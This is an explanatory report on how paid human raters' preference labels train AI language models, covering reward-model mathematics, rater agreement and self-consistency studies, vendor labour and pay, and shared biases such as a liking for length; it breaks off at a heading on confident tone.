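# Paid Human Raters in AI Training: Errors, Shifting Standards and Accountability Across Countries

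## How paid raters' judgements train a model

Companies that develop AI language models pay people to judge what the models write. These people, called raters here, may read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, score a single answer against a checklist, or write the checklist. Developers use these judgements to train the model to produce more of what the raters approved. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Few raters work directly for a developer. Most are contractors of a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters. They follow guidelines, which are written instructions on what counts as a good or acceptable response.

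A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this aim differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that models with only this training often invent facts, produce toxic text or ignore the request. No formula defines a helpful answer, so developers need raters to judge answers. They often ask for comparisons, since most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

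### From one comparison to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method's statistics, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt, the text a user sends to the model, was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking a current source. The person comparing the answers chose the second.

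That choice is a preference label, a record of which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. It holds very little information. The Ramaphosa answer was more up to date than the other answer, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led the rater to choose it.

Developers collect labels by the thousand and use them to build a reward model, which can give any response a score, including responses that no person will ever read. To make one, engineers usually take a language model, remove the last layer (the part that predicts the next word) and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then fit that number to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about choices that dates from 1952:

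P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, where both answer the same prompt. Their hidden scores, which the reward model has to estimate, are r(A) and r(B). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is the constant 2.718…, turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%. It rises to about 88% for a difference of 2 and about 95% for a difference of 3.

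For each label, the training program computes the probability that the reward model's current scores assign to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model to raise that probability. It does this by reducing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The push on the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.12 if the chosen response already leads by 2 and about 0.88 if it trails by 2. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore move the reward model most, whether the rater noticed something that others had missed or clicked the wrong button.

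The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. It also has one score per response and nothing that varies by rater. If raters choose A over B 73 times in 100, the best fit puts A's score about 1 above B's. This gap is the same whether every rater wavers between the two or 73 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B.

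Next the developer trains the language model itself. The model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the language model in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to what raters compared, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the language model departs from its starting version. The training target is then the average score minus a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate this divergence, developers take the logarithm of how much more likely a response is under the new model than under the starting version, and average it over the responses the new model writes.

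The model that does best on this target has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

In this formula, y is any possible response to a given prompt, and r(y) is its score. The starting model, also called the reference model, produces y with probability π_ref(y), and the ideal trained model produces it with probability π(y). The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty, exp means e raised to the power in brackets, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible responses gives probabilities that add up to one, and this distribution is written π*. The formula follows because the training target equals a constant minus β times the divergence of π from π*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is π*.

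When β is small, the penalty is weak, and training can turn a moderate majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. Suppose that the starting model writes only A or B, each half of the time, and that A leads by 1, which corresponds to a 73% majority of raters. The ideal trained model then writes A 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. A response that the starting model would never write has π_ref(y) = 0 and stays at zero, so raters can shift the odds only among responses that the model could already produce. Real training runs only approximate this optimum.

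*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the equation for the optimum to express the score r(y) as β times the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and cancels when two scores are subtracted. A developer can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the preference labels, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. The method makes the same assumption about the labels as before, and mistakes in them still affect training.

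### InstructGPT's forty contractors

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, became the landmark case of this procedure for general-purpose assistants. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the vendor Scale AI. The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

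Raters scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt, between four and nine of them, with ties allowed. Ranking produced many comparisons for little labour, since a single ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs for the reward model. To limit costs, OpenAI had only one contractor make most comparisons, which left it with few chances to see where a second person would have chosen differently.

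OpenAI selected the raters with a test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own answers on each task. The test thus favoured people whose judgement already resembled that of the researchers. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, for which the informal pass mark was 6 out of 7, and named the cultural groups whose sensitive speech they felt able to identify. Of the 19 raters who later answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

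OpenAI changed its guidelines for raters between the labelling of the training data and the final evaluation. During labelling, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. For borderline cases in that evaluation, raters had to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task.

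OpenAI also hired a separate group of raters who had contributed no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. This suggests that the model had not merely picked up the habits of 40 individuals. It is weaker evidence about the wider public, because the new raters came from the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of their contractors, of the researchers who wrote the guidelines and answered questions in a shared chat room, and, through the prompts, of OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right one to follow.

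### The workforce in 2025 and 2026

Forty raters can share a chat room with the researchers who use their labels, but in the industry that grew up afterwards, other companies stand between raters and developers. A developer orders data from a vendor, the vendor may leave recruitment or part of the work to a subcontractor, and the rater deals with whichever company is next in the chain. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the vendors that supply OpenAI, Meta and others, and calls them labour middlemen.

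Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes this process from a rater's point of view. Katya, a pseudonym, had lost work in content marketing to AI. She answered an advertisement from Crossing Hurdles for copywriting from $45 an hour, which led her to Mercor's website, where an AI system interviewed her. After a background check, and with monitoring software on her computer, she joined several hundred people who were writing sample prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her whose model the data would train. Her next assignment was to assess conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English.

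Katya's two jobs roughly match the two kinds of rating work. Generalists judge everyday conversations for qualities that most educated people can assess, such as whether the chatbot followed the instruction and struck the right tone. Specialists write and judge material in their own profession, and vendors compete for them. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reported that some workers were making $1,000.

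Such figures are the top of the pay range. Lora Kelley reported in *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Either most of them work very short days or most earn far less than the advertised maximum. Pay for similar work also varies between vendors. The job board AITraining.jobs compiled *The AI Training Rate Card* from vendors' own advertisements. It compares median hourly rates for roles open to US residents in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

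The size of the workforce is harder to determine. Mercor counts about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week, while Scale AI claims a pool of about 700,000 graduates, according to the excerpt from Dzieza's report in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. These figures can't be added together because the first counts people working each week and the second counts potential workers. Investors' valuations are a rough sign of scale. Advisor Perspectives reports valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI and $10 billion for Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023.

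Information on where raters live is even poorer. The raters in the InstructGPT survey were mainly Americans and people from South and Southeast Asia. The pay comparison is for US residents, so it cannot show what a rater in Manila or Dhaka earns. Developers publish little about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed three years of public documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It found that developers mostly described the format of the rating task, but gave few details of how they chose and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

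### What people still judge

Human comparisons are no longer the only training signal. In software, a program can test whether code runs and prints the right output, so a model can improve by trial and error without a rater. Liu and colleagues treat this method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, as an extension of RLHF. Chalkidis notes that the French developer Mistral used only problems with verifiable solutions in this stage of training its Magistral model.

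A financial analysis or an advertising text has no such test. Developers have responded by spending billions of dollars to have professionals write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, according to Dzieza's report in 凤凰网. With these lists, often called rubrics, a response can be scored point by point. The expert's judgement then comes earlier in the process and affects more responses, because a preference label concerns only one pair, while a criterion, including any flaw in it, applies to every response scored with it.

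Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model judges responses in place of human raters but follows principles that people write. Chalkidis finds that the industry increasingly relies on model-generated data for both the responses and the judgements of them.

Developers' current statements confirm that raters are still part of the process but don't indicate how large a part they play. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that models generate. It also has a section headed "Crowd workers". The card for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, has one too, which begins on the same page as the sections on training data and usage policy. When Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whose long reviews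 of these cards concentrate on what is new, headed the corresponding part of his review "The Usual Model Training Summary" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

The tasks left to people mostly have no answer key. Raters decide whether a reply's tone suits the user, whether the reply does what the user meant, and which of two defensible answers is better. Professionals define good work in their fields, and other workers check the professionals' work. Developers have no independent result to test these judgements against, so mistakes are harder to find than in mathematics or code.

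### Where error can enter

Mistaken labels look the same as sound ones in the data, so it matters where the mistakes come from. Some come from raters, who may overlook a false statement, misread the prompt or lose concentration late in a shift. Others come from the guidelines, and careful rating does not correct them. If OpenAI's instructions had ranked the wrong quality first, the contractors who followed them most carefully would have repeated the mistake most consistently.

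The vendor also influences the labels by deciding whom to hire, how much to explain about a task's purpose and which work passes review. The mix of raters can distort the result even when every label is an honest and competent judgement. A reward model fitted to labels from people in a few countries, or in one profession, estimates what those people prefer, and a weak penalty in training then magnifies the preference of their majority.

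The last source of error is the aggregation rule, which a developer uses to combine several raters' judgements into one training signal. Averaging can cancel accidental slips when more than one person judges an item, but most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater. Even with more raters, averaging cannot remove a mistake that most of them share. And where raters disagree because they want different things, a single Bradley–Terry score shows a narrow lead for one response but not that the raters were split into two groups with different preferences.

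## How often raters agree with each other and with themselves

A developer can check whether raters agree by having two of them judge the same pair of responses, and whether a rater is consistent by having that person judge the same pair twice. Both checks require extra labour, which OpenAI mostly avoided with InstructGPT by giving most comparisons to only one contractor. Researchers have since run such checks on several public datasets.

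### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high by chance alone. Two raters who choose between two responses at random agree about half the time. If they instead each mark 10% of responses as harmful at random, without reading them, they agree on about 82%.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

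κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons and each chooses the first response half of the time. Then p_e is 0.5 and κ = 0.23/0.5 = 0.46.

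On a scale from 1 to 5, a 2 against a 3 is a milder disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa therefore counts each disagreement by its size, often by the square of the gap, so that a gap of four points weighs sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha does the same for any number of raters, including when some of them skipped some items:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels that different raters gave to the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. For a two-way choice, each disagreement counts as 1. In the example above, D_o = 0.27 and D_e = 0.5, so alpha is also 0.46.

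### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement can be converted into accuracy, but only with two strong assumptions: every comparison has a right answer, and raters make their mistakes independently. If each rater is right with probability p, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%. On these assumptions, a panel can be accurate even when kappa is only 0.46. But p ≈ 0.16 also solves the equation, because raters who are usually wrong can agree with each other just as often as raters who are usually right. Kappa therefore can't be used to detect errors that most raters share.

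Mistakes are often not independent, because raters tend to find the same items hard. Suppose 46% of comparisons are so obvious that every rater gets them right, and everyone guesses on the other 54%. Two raters again agree 73% of the time, but each is now right only 73% of the time. A majority vote of three raters does no better, because it is still right only half the time on the comparisons they guess.

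Many comparisons also have no right answer, so raters can disagree without either making a mistake. If 84% of people prefer one style of reply and 16% prefer another, two raters chosen at random will agree about 73% of the time. A majority vote among three randomly chosen raters will favour the larger group's preference about 93% of the time.

### How filtering raises agreement

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher agreement than in this example. The dataset, which the chip company Nvidia released for training reward models, contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries or regions. The vendor Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another vendor, Translated, supplied those for prompts in 13 languages other than English. Three to five people independently judged each comparison on a scale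 from −3 (first response much better) to +3 (second much better), with no zero. Weighted kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual comparisons and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the general, scientific and coding ones.

These figures describe the labels that remained after filtering. Wang and colleagues first removed every comparison in which at least one rater had marked neither response as valid. From each remaining comparison, they kept the three labels closest to one another, dropping the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. The rounded average of the three became the final label. They attribute the high agreement to this filtering, strict recruitment and quality control.

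Suppose that five raters give −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3. The rule keeps the closest three labels, 2, 2 and 3, and the comparison enters the dataset as a clear win for the second response. Two of the five raters preferred the first response, one of them strongly, but neither label counts towards kappa. If raters could only choose one response or the other, this rule would turn pure guesswork into perfect agreement, because at least three of any five choices would match. The effect is smaller on a six-step scale and absent when a comparison has only three raters, though the rule that drops wide disagreements still applies to those comparisons.

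Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much filtering can raise measured agreement. In their study, 33 students on a graduate computing course judged 720 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, with two students judging each comparison on a scale from −2 to +2. Weighted kappa was 0.43. It rose to 0.72 when the researchers left out the comparisons on which the two students were three or four points apart, about 13% of the total. A developer may have good reason to discard such items, since a reward model learns little from contradictory labels. But a kappa calculated afterwards covers only the comparisons that people found easy to agree on, so it can't be compared with a figure for unfiltered data.

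The two vendors' raters in HelpSteer3 also used the scale differently. Labels from Scale AI's raters cluster near −2 and +2, while those from Translated's raters cluster around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, explicitly or not, to give strong verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that different models answered them about equally well. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations users had with ChatGPT before April 2023.

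The evidence that easy prompts explain the cluster around the middle is mixed. HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset with ShareGPT prompts, has the same cluster, which fits this explanation. However, the coding prompts in HelpSteer3 also came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's raters gave strong verdicts on those. Good and bad answers may differ more sharply in code than in conversation. Separating the vendor's influence from that of the prompts would require both vendors to rate the same comparisons.

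The difference in style probably explains the lower multilingual kappa. When labels bunch together, chance agreement rises and kappa falls, even if raters are no further apart. The standard deviation of the final labels was 1.70 in the multilingual group and 2.04 in the general group. If individual labels had a similar spread, the average squared gap between two raters was about 0.83 in the multilingual group and 0.87 in the general group, so Translated's raters were at least as close to each other as Scale AI's.

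### The same rater twice

Agreement between raters doesn't show whether each rater would give the same answer again. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, the students judged the same material in two formats at different times. They compared two responses directly in one format and scored each response separately from 1 to 5 in the other. A student's separate scores implied the same choice (one response, the other, or neither) as that student's direct comparison 60% of the time. Two different students made the same direct choice 59% of the time. The difference in kappa was slightly larger, at 0.50 for students against themselves and 0.40 for students against each other.

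The format also affected which items raters disagreed on. Only about a quarter of the items with wide disagreement in one format also had it in the other. Disagreement on an item therefore does not always mean that the item is ambiguous. Raters may agree on it when asked in another way, but disagree on other items.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters agree with themselves within a single sitting. They invited back 530 of the people whose feedback makes up the PRISM dataset. Each participant talked with four models at once, then ranked the four conversations and also scored each from 0 to 100. The highest-scored model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Over the whole ranking, the average Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two orderings match, was 0.57. Ties aside, this means that people's rankings and scores put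 about 79% of pairs in the same order.

People's general views looked steadier. When participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is an easier test, because people naturally endorse their own words. Nearly half also edited the text when given the chance, though the edits were mostly small. Still, someone may hold a stable view about what AI systems should be like and waver between two particular answers.

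### Ratings without a settled preference

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings may not record preferences at all, an idea they take from survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost random answers, as if they had no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

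To look for this in feedback on AI, the researchers searched two public datasets for cases in which one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains scores that people in many countries gave to models' responses to prompts they had chosen themselves. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains judgments by 100 raters in the United States of how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. A language model had written the prompts at graded levels of harm, and Li, Mire and colleagues chose mostly borderline ones, on which people were likely to disagree.

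Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether individual raters scored similar prompts consistently. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. In PRISM, they counted prompts as near-duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.9. They lowered the threshold to 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

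The researchers then took the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, and sorted them into four types:

- They called 25 of them non-attitudes, scores with no preference behind them. One person had scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.
- Another 14 were constructed preferences, which depend on what the rater happens to notice. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced at one moment and evasive at another.
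- Four were measurement artefacts, signs that the rater had misread or misunderstood the task. In one, the model had merely repeated the user's question, and the rater gave this 47 points and 1 point.
- The last was a genuine preference that had not yet settled, about a model that agreed with a political statement.

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency affects a group's verdict. For each PluriHarms rater, they measured how much the scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation among randomly grouped prompts. Raters with a ratio below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than those above it. According to the paper, leaving out the raters with high ratios reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

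### How well these findings hold up

The PRISM percentage does not measure how often people contradict themselves, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, a rater gave different scores to different responses, which is what a rater should do if one is better. An appendix to the paper uses the same threshold of 0.9 but reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9%. The paper doesn't explain why this is so far from 19.9%. The larger count may have matched pairs by prompt alone. PRISM participants scored up to four responses to each opening prompt, so such a count would include thousands of pairs of different responses that participants were supposed to tell apart.

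The 44 classified cases are a cleaner test, but a narrow one. The researchers selected them because the scores differed by 15 points or more, so the 57% they called non-attitudes is a share of large inconsistencies, not of all ratings, as they acknowledge. They also used the content of an exchange to classify it, so their finding that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes partly restates their view that nobody can have a real preference about a greeting.

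It is also unclear whether PRISM participants scored each response on its own or against the others. The slider's end labels, "Terrible" and "Perfect", suggest the former. But participants could see several responses as they set the sliders, and might give the same greeting 100 beside three poor replies and 50 beside three better ones. Kirk and colleagues conceded that the scale adds some noise to each person's scores because it demands more thought than a simple choice.

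After the opening turn, participants saw two responses from the same model, which could be word for word the same. Some may have raised one slider just to pick one. Some of the 44 replies refer to details of a particular conversation, such as earlier advice on investing, so they were more likely shown twice in the same turn than on separate occasions. If so, the different scores reflect how people choose between identical replies, not whether their preferences last.

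In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts. For four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to seem more harmful. In one of these four, the first prompt asked about the grades a school records and the second about the personal details it records, and their average scores were 28 and 51. The 35.7% figure includes every gap of 15 points as an inconsistency, even when the gap was in the direction the researchers expected.

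The other three pairs, which one researcher judged to be equivalent, give a better estimate of how often a change in wording shifts a rater's score. On these, raters' two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for reverse-engineering an app and 24% for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave 100 to one wording of the reactor request and 0 to the other. Some raters may have seen a real difference between the prompts, since raters as a group scored one reactor prompt 15 points above the other. The estimate also rests on only three pairs.

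The 13-point difference is harder to interpret, because the ratio behind it uses prompts that share a theme rather than near-duplicates, and such prompts can differ greatly in harm. A rater who gives five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be making careful distinctions that a rater who gives all five 90 is not, but the varied scores raise the ratio and the identical ones lower it. Strict raters would therefore look consistent because they put whole themes near the top of the scale.

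It is also unclear where the 18.6% figure comes from. The appendix reports that the verdicts of five-person panels changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when the panels came only from raters with low ratios, and for 11 when they came only from raters with high ratios. Seventeen prompts is 11.3%. Adding the 11 gives 18.7%, but the verdicts on those 11 changed when the supposedly more consistent raters were left out. Verdicts on borderline prompts are also unstable whoever rates them. If 60% of raters consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five reach opposite majority verdicts 43% of the time. The researchers drew panels repeatedly, which reduces some of this instability, but the paper doesn't compare the results with those from randomly chosen groups of the same size.

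### Inattention and better models of noise

Inattention is a simpler explanation for a rater giving one greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items, but they present no analysis of attention checks. They do show that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict a rater's variance ratio, so a vendor could not screen out inconsistent raters by background. This does not rule out inattention, since anyone can lose concentration. Their point that inconsistency varies with wording and content is stronger evidence against inattention, although people may skim technical prompts more than simple ones.

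Another reply accepts the noise and proposes to model it. Developers can extend the Bradley–Terry formula with a number c for each rater:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(c_j · (r(A) − r(B)))

The best-fitting c_j is large when rater j's choices follow the scores closely and near 0 when they have nothing to do with the scores, in which case the rater's labels barely affect the reward model. Similar terms can represent how hard each item is. Labels from a rater who wavers can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can defensibly train on it.

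They object that a single measure of noise merges cases that need different treatment. A developer should discard a label with no preference behind it, but should rewrite a question that raters misunderstand. This objection is sound. If most raters prefer detail, a perfectly consistent rater who takes "helpful" to mean "brief" would get a low c_j, just like one who clicks at random. They also argue that the inconsistency they found leans towards lenient harm ratings and so isn't symmetrical noise. This argument is weaker because it depends on the variance ratio.

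### Four causes of disagreement

Whether a disagreement is noise therefore depends on its cause. A careless rater has misread or skipped something. A rater with no settled opinion has read everything and could go either way. Two careful raters may also read a word such as "helpful" differently, one looking for information and the other for emotional support, or they may understand it the same way and want different things from an AI system. In principle, three tests can separate these cases:

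| Cause | Does the rater repeat the label later? | Does the rater get clear-cut items right? | Does defining the word end the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often not | Not reliably | No |
| No settled opinion | Often not | Yes | Sometimes |
| Different readings of a word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different values | Yes | Yes | No |

How common each cause is depends on which disagreements one examines. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared labels in Anthropic's HH dataset, an early public collection of preference labels, with the scores of eight reward models. For 7% of the labels, all eight models scored the response that the rater had rejected higher. Three people then relabelled a sample of the data and explained their choices. When their judgements and all eight models contradicted the original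 label, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to plain mislabelling. In one case, a user planning a date had already thought of board games and asked for other activities, but the label favoured a response that suggested board games.

The results were nearly the opposite when the three new judges disagreed among themselves. Mislabelling accounted for only 2% of those cases. In 29% the judges applied different criteria, and in 37% they applied the same criteria but differed in how strict they were. Another 28% were matters of taste, such as travel suggestions for a user the judges knew nothing about. The sample was only 160 comparisons, and reward models can share the mistakes of the people whose labels trained them. Even so, a check for obvious mistakes would not have resolved most of these disagreements.

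Differing interpretations of the instructions are the hardest cause of disagreement to detect by having raters judge the same items again, because each rater keeps applying the same interpretation. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately told their students to judge "quality" without defining it, so some of the disagreement they measured may have arisen because students understood the word differently. Researchers can test for this by interviewing raters or giving half of them a precise definition and comparing the results.

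PluriHarms offers some evidence of lasting differences between raters. Li and colleagues found that AI safety models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to the individual rater, which would be impossible if disagreement were only random noise. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, while those with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. But the measured traits explained just 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Much of the difference between raters therefore has other sources, which may include different values, different readings of "harmful" and different habits in using a scale from 0 to 100.

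Most preference datasets cannot show whether raters agree with themselves, because the same person seldom judges the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. The repeats would expose careless and undecided raters, but would not show when two raters consistently mean different things by the same word.

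## Errors that raters share, and how training enlarges them

A mistake that most raters make consistently looks like a reliable preference, however many labels a developer buys.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose that raters prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that slips such as wrong clicks then reverse a share ε of the labels at random. The recorded probability is

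p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

As long as ε is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of 50% as p. With p = 73% and ε = 20%, A still wins 64% of comparisons, but its lead in score falls from 1 to about 0.57. A developer can compensate for this weaker signal by buying more labels.

An error that raters share can make the worse answer appear better. Suppose a longer answer deserves a score 0.2 lower than a shorter one, but raters' liking for length adds 0.5. The longer answer then appears better by 0.3 and wins σ(0.3), or 57%, of comparisons. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of that win rate is about 5 percentage points, and a cautious developer might call the result a tie. After 10,000, it is about half a point, and the developer can be confident, but wrong, that the longer answer is better.

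Training then enlarges the error. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting odds of the longer answer by e^(0.3/β). If β = 0.1 and the starting odds are even, the new odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, so the model writes the longer answer about 95% of the time. The table compares this result with the results for accurate labels and for random mistakes.

| What determines the labels | Longer answer wins | Its fitted lead in score | Trained model writes it |
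|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| Quality, with 20% of labels reversed at random | 47% | −0.12 | 23% |
| Quality plus a liking for length worth 0.5 | 57% | +0.30 | 95% |

A bias of 0.5 can reverse only those comparisons in which the better response leads by less than 0.5. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that mistakes on such close calls are especially harmful. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's HH dataset after swapping some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. Random swaps halved the chosen response's average lead when they affected 16% of labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The small model still picked the preferred response more than 61% of the time with 30% of labels swapped, and its accuracy fell to chance only at 50%. When Wu swapped the 30% of comparisons with the narrowest score gaps, the small model reversed 40% of its preferences,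 compared with 23% when the swaps fell on the widest gaps.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that averaging ratings doesn't remove a bias that pushes most raters the same way, even when they judge independently. They suggest that strain could cause such a bias, because raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions might come to favour responses that offer quick and strong emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis and propose a way to test it. The evidence for three other shared biases is much better.

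### Length

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest tendency for people to choose longer answers. Longer answers may also be more complete, so this kind of correlation cannot show whether people chose them for their length or for their additional content.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two by experiment. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness) and leave the rest alone. For example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise became a long one about "consistent physical activity" and "muscular fortification". The model then rewrote the exaggerated version in plain language, so that both answers in a pair showed the effects of machine rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature,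 as did four reward models and three commercial language models.

The automatic judges chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. Averaged over the five features, exaggeration had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). Reward models and people disagreed least on list formatting, differing on only about 15% of pairs.

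Some of what looks like rater bias therefore arises when the reward model generalises from raters' labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind the four reward models. When only one of the two responses had list-style formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. They may have had a good reason in each case, such as a question that called for steps. But a reward model trained on those choices can learn to favour lists even for questions that need a paragraph.

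In Wu's experiment, swapping half of the labels removed all information about what people preferred, but the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with length. A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the raters favoured them.

### Confident tone

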